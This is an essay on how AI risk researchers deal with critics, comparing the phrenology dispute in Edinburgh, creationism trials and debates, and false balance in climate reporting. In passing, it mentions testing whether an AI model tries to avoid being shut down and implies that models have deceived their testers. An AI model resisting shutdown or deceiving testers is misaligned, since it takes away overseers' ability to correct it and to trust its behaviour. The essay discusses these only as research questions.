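# How AI Risk Researchers Deal with Critics from Outside Mainstream Science

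## How scientists decide who counts as a scientist

AI risk researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some work at universities, some at the companies that build AI, and others write from small institutes or on online forums. Their central claim is that people could lose control of systems much more capable than themselves if those systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them. Much of the argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a machine's final goal, it will usually be more likely to reach it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so very different goals can lead to the same dangerous behaviour. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey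 Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it, but other scientists of similar standing think the fear is baseless.

A researcher who holds this view will therefore face critics in print and on social media, and can answer them, say nothing, or talk with them to find out exactly where they disagree. Answering takes time and can make a poor objection look like one side of an even debate, which is how false balance arises in news reporting. Saying nothing can look like having no reply, and a critic whom everyone ignored may turn out to have been right. Researchers are sensitive to this possibility because their own field spent years on the fringe.

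A quick way to avoid answering critics is to question their expertise. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe from AI, did this in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), where his types of sceptic include "Non-Experts" and "Wrong Experts". The wrong experts are accomplished AI researchers who have not worked on safety. Critics also define expertise in a way that includes their own side and excludes their opponents. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), they commonly complain that many leading figures in AI safety do not write code and so cannot judge the risk.

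### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). It refers to the way scientists publicly describe science (its people, methods, knowledge, values and organisation) to distinguish it from what they call non-science. Philosophers had long looked for a criterion to separate the two. Under Karl Popper's, the best known, a theory is not scientific if no observation could refute it. By 1983 many scholars had given up on finding a criterion that worked in every case, but school administrators still included chemistry in the curriculum and left out alchemy, and journal editors still rejected manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn wanted to know how people make these distinctions in practice and what they gain by making them.

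His most useful case is the early nineteenth-century quarrel over phrenology in Edinburgh. Franz Joseph Gall, a physician and anatomist, had taught that the brain is the organ of the mind, with separate organs for faculties such as combativeness, benevolence and wit, and that the size of each organ reflects the strength of its faculty. Phrenologists believed that the skull takes the shape of the brain, and that its bumps therefore reveal a person's character. The *Edinburgh Review* attacked the doctrine in 1803 and again in 1815 (Dyde, *George Combe and common sense*, 2014). It survived both attacks, and Gall's pupil Johann Spurzheim and the Edinburgh phrenologist George Combe passed for legitimate scientists until at least 1820. Combe's book *The Constitution of Man* had sold 100,000 copies in Britain by 1860, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Phrenology and Edinburgh*.

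The two camps disagreed about religion, about method, and about who was fit to judge.

Combe claimed that phrenology could supply the philosophical basis of a true Christianity, and phrenologists explained piety by the size of an organ of "veneration". The anatomists answered that a man with a religious mission could not weigh evidence impartially. They had their own motive for saying so, because scientists at the time hoped to keep peace with the Church by staying out of religious matters. Sir William Hamilton, a professor of history at the university and Combe's fiercest opponent, told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that phrenology led to fatalism, materialism and atheism. He later insisted that he had not called it false for that reason. He was questioning the phrenologists' judgment, arguing that people who could so misjudge where their doctrine led had probably misjudged the facts as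 well.

The objection to method was stronger. Francis Jeffrey, writing against Combe in the *Edinburgh Review*, saw no reason why there should be an organ for love of children and none for love of horses. Hamilton took the point further in a text that the historian John van Wyhe reprints in *Hamilton on Phrenology*. He argued that single heads could prove nothing either way, because nobody had a standard for measuring an organ, the character traits were vague, and phrenologists could always explain a mismatch by appealing to "temperament" or "activity". So Hamilton looked for general claims that would refute the doctrine if they were false. Gall held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, governs sexual appetite, and that it is smaller in females than in males in proportion to the rest of the brain. Hamilton weighed more than a thousand brains from over fifty species, by his own count,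 and reported the reverse, with a ratio of 1 to 7 in women and 1 to 8 in men. He also inspected several hundred skulls and found that all of them had frontal sinuses, which are hollows in the forehead bone whose extent nobody can tell from outside. They lay over sixteen of the supposed organs. Combe did not concede, and replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

Hamilton and Combe disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. Combe thought the anatomists had disqualified themselves, because most had already declared their contempt for it. He told his audiences to look at nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo and Harvey, whom the authorities of their day had also refused to believe. Hamilton saw no use in presenting fine anatomical points to an ignorant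 public.

Hamilton and Combe tried arbitration for a while. Hamilton, Spurzheim and Combe's *Correspondence Relative to Phrenology* (1828) collects the newspaper letters in which they argued about it afterwards. Each side named one umpire, and those two chose a third. Hamilton set out fourteen phrenological propositions, each with a counter-proposition, and in 1827 he brought the umpires about a dozen skulls that Spurzheim had picked out of the Paris catacombs. Combe objected that Spurzheim had chosen them for their extreme shapes, and that nobody knew for certain the people's ages or, in some cases, even their sex. The umpires agreed that they could not establish satisfactory facts from such material. They then took on the dissections themselves, which Combe thought might take years. Combe had never much liked the arrangement, and he asked why three men should decide the matter when "a hundred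 thousand educated men in Britain" were able to.

Edinburgh's institutions excluded phrenologists without waiting for the umpires' decision. In April 1827 Combe asked to reply at the end of a public lecture that Hamilton was giving inside the university, but the governing body refused because he was not one of its members. He replied in the Assembly Rooms instead, before nearly six hundred people. Gieryn reports that the Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls, that the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed their questions to be raised, and that Combe could not get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. In 1836 he stood for the university's chair of logic and lost to Hamilton. Van Wyhe suspects that the attacks on phrenology had helped Hamilton's career. Meanwhile, physiological psychology adopted some of Gall's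 ideas without Combe being admitted to the scientific community, so the anatomists kept their authority.

### What the line is for

The anatomists described science as narrow, exact and specialized because their rivals were sweeping, approximate and popular. Scientists with different rivals have described it differently. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, had to contend with the Church, which held authority over nature and schooling, and with engineers, who took the credit for steam and the telegraph. He presented science as practical and factual when arguing against the Church, but as theoretical when arguing against the engineers. He told the engineers' supporters that science was a search for unseen causes and a form of high culture that, like the *Iliad*, needed no practical justification. Gieryn rightly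 does not accuse him of bad faith, since science is all of these things and Tyndall emphasized the ones that suited each opponent.

Gieryn found scientists using boundary-work for three purposes. Tyndall wanted to enlarge the authority of science and its share of public money. The Edinburgh anatomists wanted to expel rivals who also called themselves scientists, which is done mainly by labeling them "pseudo" or "amateur". The third purpose is to protect scientists' autonomy, and Gieryn's example is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration wanted to restrict publication because it feared that the Soviet Union was turning open American research into weapons. The panel responded by sharply separating science from technology. It said that universities produce basic knowledge, not instructions for making hardware, so the leaks must come from somewhere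 else. But the same report blurred that distinction when it discussed funding, reminding legislators that American technology depends on basic science and hinting that the funding was too low.

### Whether the line is in the right place

All this explains how people draw a boundary and what they gain from it. Gieryn does not try to answer whether they have drawn it in the right place. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), he found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. This does not make phrenology as good as anatomy. Hamilton may well have wanted a university chair, but the hollows in the forehead exist regardless of his motives.

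Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) have since tested phrenology directly in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*. They used brain scans of 5,724 people, measured the curvature of each scalp at about 41,000 points, and looked for links with facts about the person's life that could stand in for Gall's faculties, such as the number of sexual partners for "amativeness". They found none. This part of the test is weaker than the sample size suggests, because some of the stand-ins were partly a joke and the team had to drop about half of the faculties for lack of data. Their second result is stronger evidence against phrenology. The folding of the brain explained almost none of the shape of the scalp above it, so nobody can learn about the brain from bumps on the head.

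The anatomists were right to reject skull-reading, but they were not right about everything. Parker Jones and colleagues call Gall's idea that the brain has functionally distinct parts "prescient", and according to *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, a 2026 review, phrenology's failures prompted much of the brain research that followed. Hamilton, meanwhile, concluded from his weighings that the cerebellum serves nutrition, which no physiologist now believes. Deciding who counts as a scientist is a crude way to sort ideas, because the same person can hold both good and bad ones.

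AI risk researchers now face the objection that Hamilton and Jeffrey made to Combe. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, step by step, the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, not science, and that claims about AI destroying humanity fall into this category. Hamilton's example is worth following here. He also found phrenology slippery, but he thought it had too many able defenders to be dismissed unexamined, and that answering its factual claims with reasoning was "not to refute, but to recommend" it. So he looked for the parts he could test. Some parts of AI risk can be tested too, such as whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, although an experiment to find out whether a future system would kill everyone would be too dangerous to run.

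### Five kinds of critic

Critics differ in what they know and in what they stand to gain. A *specialist critic* does research in the field under criticism. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who in 2022 published a paper against the usual argument for existential risk, are a rare example. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports hardly any other academic work that develops such a position rigorously. A *critic from another field* is an accomplished scholar whose expertise lies elsewhere, like Hamilton, who called himself "a mere anatomical interloper". An *interested critic* stands to gain money, office or influence if people believe the criticism. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, a company that builds AI, when he expressed scepticism about speculative and futuristic predictions about AI.

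An *unaffiliated critic* has no relevant post or known credentials but may still have a good argument. Combe was in this position when the university would not let him speak. A *critic who rejects mainstream science* makes a case that depends on setting aside well-established findings or methods, as creationists did when they tried to get creationism taught in biology lessons in Arkansas public schools.

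The kinds of critic overlap, and where some people fit depends on how the field is defined. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the present harms of AI, has questioned how much attention worries about extinction deserve. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a definition of AI safety that covers all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, work on algorithmic bias belongs to the field and Gebru is a specialist critic. But the same paper gives evidence that people in the field often treat such work as marginal or as outside it altogether, which would make her a visitor.

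None of these labels measures the quality of an argument. Combe was wrong about phrenology but right about the skulls, and the umpires agreed with him on that point. Andreessen has a financial stake in the outcome, but he also argues that the feared machine is a contradiction because it would be clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly or fail over a bug. His investments do not determine whether that argument is sound. A critic's ignorance of the field does not show that the criticism is wrong either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 per cent of the AI experts in its survey did not know the term instrumental convergence, and that those less familiar with the field's concepts tended to worry less. The paper suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the literature. That may be true, but people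 who find an idea silly also tend not to read about it, and a survey of this kind cannot show which causes which.

Judging critics by their standing is riskier in a small field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums and prize competitions and noted that its members rely heavily on trust and reputation. They saw a risk that members would all come to think alike. Such a group can easily dismiss a stranger's objection, even though it may be one that no insider would have raised.

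### Denial and scepticism

The label that carries the most weight is science denial, which means rejecting a well-supported finding because it is unwelcome and accepting evidence only when it confirms a prior belief. A sceptic may doubt the same finding just as strongly but will change position when the evidence changes. The difference shows only over time, in how a person responds to contrary evidence, and even then it can be hard to judge. When Hamilton's measurements went against him, Combe pleaded that phrenology was not exact. Spurzheim changed his position, if Hamilton read the newspaper report of Spurzheim's lecture correctly, and began to teach something close to Hamilton's view of the sinuses without admitting that he had ever taught anything else.

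Yampolskiy wrote that many "deniers" of AI risk call themselves sceptics. Calling someone a denier implies that they reject a well-supported finding, such as evolution or human-caused warming. Experts on AI do not agree that widely that it may cause human extinction, so doubting this does not by itself make someone a denier. The term better fits someone who rejects a narrower finding that already has strong evidence, such as a person who keeps insisting, whatever the test results, that no AI model has ever deceived its testers.

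## Evolution: refusing the debate and testifying in court

Evolution is well established, but its most persistent critics reject its findings outright. Creationists hold that God made living things in separate kinds, and many, following Genesis, believe the earth is only a few thousand years old. Supporters of intelligent design (ID), a movement that grew up in the 1990s, argue that some parts of living things are too intricate to have evolved and must have had a designer, whom they usually decline to name. Biologists regard the matter as closed, yet they still had to decide what to do when creationists challenged them to debates or won seats on the boards that set school curricula.

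### Unscientific, or just false?

In 1981 Arkansas passed a law that required "balanced treatment" of evolution and "creation-science" in public schools. The American Constitution forbids the state to establish a religion, so opponents of the law sued, and Judge William Overton had to decide whether creation-science was science or religion. Michael Ruse, a philosopher and historian of science, testified against the law. In testimony that the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project has put online, he said that nobody could falsify creation-science, because its supporters could fit any observation into it. He said they started from the Bible and rejected anything that disagreed with it. Overton struck the law down in January 1982, in *McLean v. Arkansas*. He listed features that a science must have, including testable claims and tentative conclusions, and found that creation-science lacked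 them.

The philosopher Larry Laudan agreed that creationism did not belong in biology lessons but thought Overton had given the wrong reasons. Creationists claim that the earth is young and that a single flood laid down most of its rocks. Geologists have tested those claims and found them false, and Laudan wanted opponents of creationism to say so. Even if creationists ignore the tests, he argued, their doctrine is still testable. He also warned that a judge who publishes a checklist for science shows creationists what to change before the next trial. R. G. A. Dolby likewise found that the usual criteria do not clearly settle whether creation-science is science, partly because it resembles what was orthodox science in the eighteenth century.

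Ruse replied that Laudan's answer would have lost the case. The Constitution bars public schools from teaching religion, but not from teaching bad science. If the plaintiffs had argued that creation-science was a science that had failed its tests, Arkansas could have gone on teaching it. Ruse (1982) also made a philosophical argument in *Creation-Science is Not Science*, that creationists explain the origin of living things by miracles, which fall outside the natural laws that scientists look for.

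Ruse was right about what a court needed. Outside court, Laudan's advice is better, because someone who wonders how old the earth is learns nothing from hearing that creationism is unscientific. Calling it unscientific also invites an argument about what counts as science. Intelligent design activists often quote Laudan to argue that nobody can define science, but *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (2006) points out that he still distinguished good science from bad. AI risk researchers rarely have to satisfy a judge, so when a critic makes a false but testable claim, they can simply show that it is false.

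### "Teach the controversy"

After the US Supreme Court ended balanced-treatment laws in 1987, supporters of intelligent design (ID) later asked for less. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes ID and has since also taken up AI, urged schools to teach the scientific controversy over evolution without requiring them to teach ID. Physics Today described this as an appeal to fairness, to give children the alternatives and let them make up their own minds. Steve Abrams, chair of the Kansas state board of education, presented it as a matter of free speech. He told Cavanagh (2005), in *Kansas Approves Standards Critical of Evolution*, that science had always been about open discussion "except in the area of evolution".

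A biology teacher has to give equal time only to views that biologists still take seriously, so a request for equal time implies that biologists are divided over whether evolution happened, which they are not. Americans were having a real dispute about religion and schools, and the slogan made this sound like a dispute within biology. Its appeal to fairness was also hard to argue against. Scientists who objected seemed to oppose open discussion, and those who came to argue seemed to confirm that there was a controversy.

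### The case for staying away

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who had testified in Arkansas, said after the trial that "debate is an art form" and is about winning arguments, not finding the truth. He thought he could tie with the creationists on a stage. In court, where they could not make speeches and had to answer direct questions about their own beliefs, he found them "terrible". The biologist Richard Dawkins worried more about what the audience sees. Creationists want "the oxygen of respectability", he said in a 2013 interview, crediting Gould with the point, so they win as soon as a scientist agrees to appear (Christian Post, *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists*).

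Eugenie Scott ran the National Center for Science Education, a non-profit that defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, from 1986 to 2014. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes how debates with creationists usually went in practice. Church buses brought the audience. The creationist could claim in one sentence that there were no transitional fossils, and the scientist needed several minutes to explain what was wrong with the claim. Scott called this the "Gish Gallop" after Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research, who could talk for most of an hour and make more errors than anyone had time to correct. She compared the scientist to the team that loses to the Harlem Globetrotters, whose good shots nobody notices. Afterwards a local teacher had to face pupils who had heard that evolution was in trouble, and the teacher might quietly stop teaching it.

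Scott did appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt. She was also willing to debate a few narrow topics, with ten minutes for a claim, five for the rebuttal and two for a reply. The Institute for Creation Research always turned that format down. In *Confronting Creationism*, Scott (2004) adds that the topic must not be whether evolution is sound science and that the setting should be neutral. She suggested written exchanges instead, because they leave room for references.

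The argument from legitimacy, as Dawkins and Scott made it, has four premises:

1. Scientists have already settled the question.
2. A scientist who shares a stage with a creationist makes creationism look like one side of a live scientific dispute, however the debate goes.
3. Looking like that is worth more to creationists than anything the scientist can gain by arguing well.
4. Declining denies it to them and costs science little.

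### Kansas, 2005

The Kansas board removed most mentions of evolution from its science standards in 1999, and a newly elected board restored them in 2001. By 2005 conservatives again had a majority, six to four. A committee of 25 was revising the standards, and eight of its members wrote a minority report that drew on intelligent design. The full committee rejected all but one of their proposals. The board then arranged trial-style hearings before three of its own members. *Kansas Spotlights Darwin's Critics* (Cavanagh, 2005) reported that all three had already suggested in public that teachers should be free to discuss alternatives to evolution.

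Kansas Citizens for Science, a local group, called for a boycott. Its resolution urged scientists not to give the board a "veneer of respectability" for a decision that everyone could predict (Krebs, 2005, *Kansas Evolution Hearings*). Alan Leshner, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, objected to holding a hearing at all. He wrote in a letter that it implied scientific conclusions rest on "expert opinion rather than on data" (Dawson, 2005, *Scientists Boycott Kansas Antievolution Hearings*). The state's education department searched worldwide for a scientist to organise the pro-evolution side and found nobody willing.

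In May 2005 the minority's 24 witnesses testified, and no scientist testified against them. Pedro Irigonegaray, a civil rights lawyer from Topeka, questioned them but called no witnesses and did not try to defend evolution. He asked about the age of the earth, which most were reluctant to discuss, and about common ancestry, which almost all rejected. Most had not read the draft standards they had come to criticise. According to the National Center for Science Education's *All over but the shouting in Kansas*, one of the three board members consoled a witness by admitting that she had not read the whole draft either. Meanwhile, scientists held their own event outside, where they briefed reporters.

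Despite the boycott, the board adopted standards critical of evolution that November by six votes to four. The conservatives lost their majority in the Republican primaries of August 2006, and Connie Morris, who had sat on the hearings panel, lost her seat, as CBS News' *Evolution Foes Defeated In Kansas* reported. Turnout was only 18 per cent, according to *Evolution Fight Shifts Direction in Kansas Vote*, and a single group had raised more than $100,000 to campaign against the majority. In February 2007 the new board restored evolution, again by six to four. Its two new members said that the board should have listened to the committee of scientists and teachers it had appointed; they did not argue about biology. The National Center for Science Education adds that the 2005 standards probably never reached a classroom. The head of Wichita's schools said that they had changed neither their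 books nor their curriculum.

### Dover, 2005

In the autumn of 2005, biologists were also answering ID in a federal court in Pennsylvania. The Dover school board had ordered that ninth-grade biology pupils hear a statement that evolution "is not a fact" and that an ID textbook was available. The teachers refused to read it, so administrators read it to the pupils. Parents sued, and the trial, *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, lasted six weeks.

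Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University, was the board's leading scientific witness. His argument, known as "irreducible complexity", was that a system that stops working when any one of its parts is missing cannot have evolved by small steps, because the incomplete versions would have been useless. Biologists answer that an incomplete version may have done a different job. For instance, the bones of the mammalian middle ear were once jawbones. Behe's examples included the immune system, and he had written in a 1996 book that the scientific literature "has no answers" about its origin.

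That line is powerful on a stage because nobody in the hall can check it, but in court Eric Rothschild, a lawyer for the parents, could spend as long on it as he needed. According to the transcript in the Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, he had Behe confirm the sentence, then handed him 58 articles on the evolution of the immune system and a stack of books. Behe had not read the books, or all of the articles, but doubted that they contained what he was looking for. He said he wanted an account that went mutation by mutation and gave the population size and the selective value of each change. He had not tried to work one out himself because he did not think it would be fruitful. Rothschild also established that Behe had searched the literature for "random mutation" but not for "transposition", a kind of mutation named in the titles of several of the articles.

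Behe replied, coherently, that showing that parts of the immune system resemble older pieces of DNA does not prove that random mutation and natural selection put them together. But the questioning showed that this is a much narrower claim than "no answers". It also showed that he held ID to a lower standard, since he admitted that nobody had published a peer-reviewed article arguing that the immune system was designed. In an exchange that Beliefnet reprints, he also agreed that astrology would count as a scientific theory under his definition.

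In a stage debate, Behe could have moved on to the next example, but the court kept him on the subject with the documents in front of him, and a single judge had to decide the case and give his reasons in writing. Cross-examination can also distort testimony, however. Judge John Jones wrote in his ruling that Behe had insisted the evidence was not "good enough". In the exchange over the articles, Rothschild used that phrase and Behe rejected it, saying the articles were excellent but about something else.

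Jones ruled in December 2005 that ID was not science and that Dover's policy was unconstitutional. He took no position on whether ID was true, as a court can if it follows Ruse. But he also went through Behe's examples and found that biologists had refuted them, as Laudan would have wanted. Dover's voters had already removed the board members who stood for re-election. Ohio's state board then withdrew a lesson plan on the "critical analysis of evolution". The National Center for Science Education's *Reactions to the Kansas vote* lists this withdrawal and Dover among the movement's setbacks.

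### Scientists who accepted

The best-known debate came later, in February 2014, when Bill Nye, who had presented a popular science programme for children, met Ken Ham, the head of the creationist organisation Answers in Genesis, at Ham's museum in Kentucky. The topic, whether creation was a viable model of origins, met Scott's condition, but the setting did not. The moderator asked what would change their minds, and their answers are a clear public example of the difference between scepticism and denial. Nye said evidence, and Ham said that nobody would ever convince him that the Bible was untrue.

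Nearly 750,000 people watched online, but that figure does not show whether any changed their minds, and commentators disagreed about whether Nye had helped or hurt his cause. Ham's gain is easier to identify. Within weeks he said the debate had boosted support for the life-size Noah's ark his organisation wanted to build and was financing through a bond sale. However, he had an obvious reason to say so, and the sale had begun before the debate.

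Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society debated the creationist Kent Hovind at a Californian university in 2004. *Then A Miracle Occurs* (2004), published by the National Center for Science Education, describes the event. When Shermer asked who believed in God, about 95 per cent of the audience raised their hands. He had hoped to reach the undecided, and a few Christians did hand him friendly notes. He thought he had won the argument but failed to win over the audience, and he decided never to take part in such a debate again.

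Kenneth Miller, a biologist who later testified at Dover, did better in Tampa, Florida, in 1981. He first asked a local scientist whether a debate could make things worse, and learned that the schools there had already agreed to teach creationism. Before a crowd of 1,700 he attacked the young earth and the flood, and left his opponent to defend them. The school board later put its plan on hold. Teachers told Miller that the debate had helped. The National Center for Science Education's *Creation-Evolution Debates* (1982) favours debating, but concedes that the Arkansas ruling, issued in the meantime, probably mattered more.

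### Project Steve

In 2001 the Discovery Institute began publishing a list of scientists who doubted that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life. Biologists could have collected a longer list, but that would have suggested that a vote could settle the question. Instead, in 2003 the National Center for Science Education started Project Steve, a statement in support of evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, could sign. The name honoured Stephen Jay Gould, who had died the year before. About one American in a hundred has such a name, so the first 220 or so signatures represented some 22,000 scientists. More than 1,400 Steves have now signed.

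The Steves were not chosen at random, so this is not a proper survey. But it showed the public how lopsided opinion was without giving creationists a platform, and the joke made clear that counting names does not settle a scientific question. Leshner had objected to the Kansas hearings on the same ground. The joke would not work where opinion is more evenly divided, as it is over AI and extinction.

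### Testing the argument for refusal

Creationists wanted to share a platform with scientists. Gish advised his followers that debates had been their most effective tool for spreading creationism, according to the National Center for Science Education, and Morris said she was "profoundly disappointed" when the scientists stayed away from Kansas. It is less certain that sharing a platform gives creationists standing, since the evidence is mostly the impressions of people who had done so. The Dover trial counts against the claim as it is usually stated, because biologists spent weeks there answering ID in public and ID came out with less standing than before. The harm seems to come from events that give both sides equal time and let them avoid questions, which are the events Scott refused.

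Scientists can gain more by arguing well in some places than in others. Miller had little to lose because he went to a town where the creationists had already won and the press was paying attention. Shermer, however, faced a hall full of his opponent's supporters.

Refusing to debate also has risks. After Dawkins declined to debate the ID advocate Stephen Meyer, Meyer's website ran the headline *Dawkins Dodges Meyer, Won’t Debate Evolution vs. Design* (2009). Scott answered the charge of cowardice with "So what?", because she thought few people would hear it and fewer would remember it. The Kansas boycott only partly supports her view. It did little harm because a lawyer questioned the witnesses, scientists talked to the press and other people organised voters. If they had all stayed at home, 24 witnesses would have spoken unopposed, the danger defenders of debating had warned of in 1982.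 Experiments have since compared silence with rebuttal more directly.

The most important difference between AI risk researchers and biologists here is that the question of AI risk is not settled. Biologists could turn down a debate and send the curious to any university textbook. AI risk researchers cannot refuse on the same grounds, but they can ask for a narrow question and a written exchange, as Scott did.

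## Climate reporting and the problem of false balance

Scientists cannot control whom a newspaper quotes beside them, even if they refuse to share a stage with their critics. Throughout the 1990s, the leading American papers quoted climate scientists alongside people who thought the warming was natural. During the same period, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reported with growing confidence that human activity played a part. The reporters were mostly following the journalistic rule of giving both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention, rather than siding with the sceptics.

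The rule of balance suits political news, where it stops a newspaper from favouring one party. Science reporters also use it to save work. A reporter with a few hours and no training in physics cannot tell whether a claim about ice cores is true, but can usually find someone who disputes it and print both claims. Nobody can then accuse the newspaper of taking sides, whichever claim is wrong. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes a description of balance used this way as "a surrogate for validity checks". Readers are left to check the claims themselves, usually with even less time than the reporter had.

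### Four newspapers, 1988 to 2002

To find out how often this happened, Boykoff and Boykoff searched four newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for news stories about global warming, leaving out editorials, letters and opinion columns. They found 3,543 stories from 1988 to 2002 and took roughly every sixth one, for a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to the warming.

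Of the 340 stories, 52.65 per cent split their space about evenly between two explanations, one in which people were adding to the warming and one in which it was entirely natural. Another 35.29 per cent gave both sides but stressed the human contribution, 6.18 per cent stressed doubt about it, and 5.88 per cent gave only the human contribution. The Boykoffs thought that stories which gave both sides but stressed the human contribution came closest to the science. So they did not object to quoting sceptics, provided that readers could tell where most scientists stood. Later writers call this weight-of-evidence reporting.

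In 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that humans were warming the planet, most newspaper stories stressed the human role, and most still did in 1989. In 1990, balanced stories outnumbered them. By then government officials had replaced scientists as the people reporters quoted most, and a small group of sceptics had made themselves available to the press. When reporters give each side equal attention, a few willing spokespeople can fill half the story, and opponents of climate policy came to see how useful this was. In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups, who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. They proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. One of their measures of success was the percentage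 of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

A weakness of the study is that the Boykoffs compared all fifteen years of coverage with a single scientific consensus, although the IPCC grew more confident over that time. Its statement that human activity had a "discernible" effect on the climate appeared in a 1996 report, so a balanced story was a smaller mistake in 1991 than in 2001.

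### Balance about what to do

The Boykoffs also coded 367 articles on what governments should do about warming. They found that 78.20 per cent gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory, and they counted this as bias too. They wrote that scientists had reached a general consensus that immediate and mandatory action was necessary.

The science journalist John Fleck objected to this in 2005 on his blog, Inkstain. He pointed out that the IPCC assembles the science for governments and leaves them to decide what to do and when. He argued that a reporter who quotes people for and against immediate cuts in emissions is therefore explaining a political debate and has not distorted anything. Fleck accepted that stories about the science could suffer from false balance. He also objected to the Boykoffs' opening example, a 2002 *Washington Post*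 story in which Bush administration officials cited "numerous uncertainties" as a reason for caution. Fleck said the reporter was describing how the officials justified their policy. In the comments, a lecturer who taught the Boykoff study conceded the point about policy but said the *Post* had let the officials' claim about the science stand without correction. Both had a point, because a dispute over policy often contains factual claims, and a reporter can present the dispute evenly and still check those claims.

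Max Boykoff later drew the same distinction. In a 2007 debate a moderator asked the Republican presidential candidates whether they believed climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". Boykoff complained in *Nature Reports Climate Change* that these were two questions, because scientists agreed about the human cause but the seriousness of the threat was a judgment that people could legitimately debate. Fleck wrote again on Inkstain in 2008 that Boykoff's complaint had in effect quietly corrected the earlier paper.

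Any field that joins a risk estimate to a policy demand can make this mistake. Suppose AI risk researchers all agreed that a certain kind of system carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and called for a ban on building it. A critic could accept the estimate and still oppose the ban, because a rival country might ignore the ban or because it would delay medical research. AI experts have no special authority on how to weigh those drawbacks. If they complain of false balance whenever such a critic appears, they are claiming a consensus that does not exist, and the public may suspect that the risk estimate was political too.

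### What two quotations do to readers

The Boykoffs counted articles and did not study their readers. They believed that balanced coverage had helped delay climate action, but Fleck pointed to surveys in which most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. Koehler (2016) tested the effect on readers experimentally in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All of them saw an exact count of how the experts divided, which is more help than any newspaper would give.

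In the first three experiments, 195, 300 and 301 online participants estimated the overall review score, out of 100, of ten unnamed films. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had disagreed about the other five. Everyone saw a table of how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. One group also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had chosen them for that reason. This group distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. In the first experiment, it gave the good films an average of 88, while the other group gave them 90, and both groups gave the mediocre films about the same score. The effect was small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.6 in the third, where participants had to rate each quotation and so could not skip it.

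The fourth experiment was closer to news reporting. Each of 393 participants saw one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On the panel, 93 per cent agreed that carbon taxes would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. The panel split 38 to 36 on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants also read one comment from each side. The comments made nearly unanimous economists seem much less so, and readers were less willing to say that there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided. Perceived agreement was about the same whether readers saw the percentages before or after the comments.

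Koehler also asked participants to predict how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, but the effect on their predictions was too weak to distinguish from chance. Readers may have remembered the percentages and still felt that the experts were at odds. Koehler suggests that people give too little thought to how a quotation was chosen, or that two opposed quotations make them picture two equal camps, but the experiments do not establish the cause. Koehler also largely avoided subjects on which people already have strong opinions, and designed the experiments to measure what readers thought of the experts. Participants in the economics experiment were asked for their own opinions, but mainly so that Koehler could control for them in the analysis.

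*When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when a mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. Estimates did not drop when people then read a statement of most experts' position, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. Imundo and Rapp concluded that reporters could use such statements "while allowing for fringe voices to be heard". Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes this passage.

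This result is compatible with Koehler's, though the two seem opposed. Koehler compared people who saw the count and the comments with people who saw only the count. A statement of consensus can offset the harm a contrarian does and still leave readers less sure than if they had read the statement alone. The wording may matter too, since a sentence saying that nearly all climate scientists agree is easier to take in than a table.

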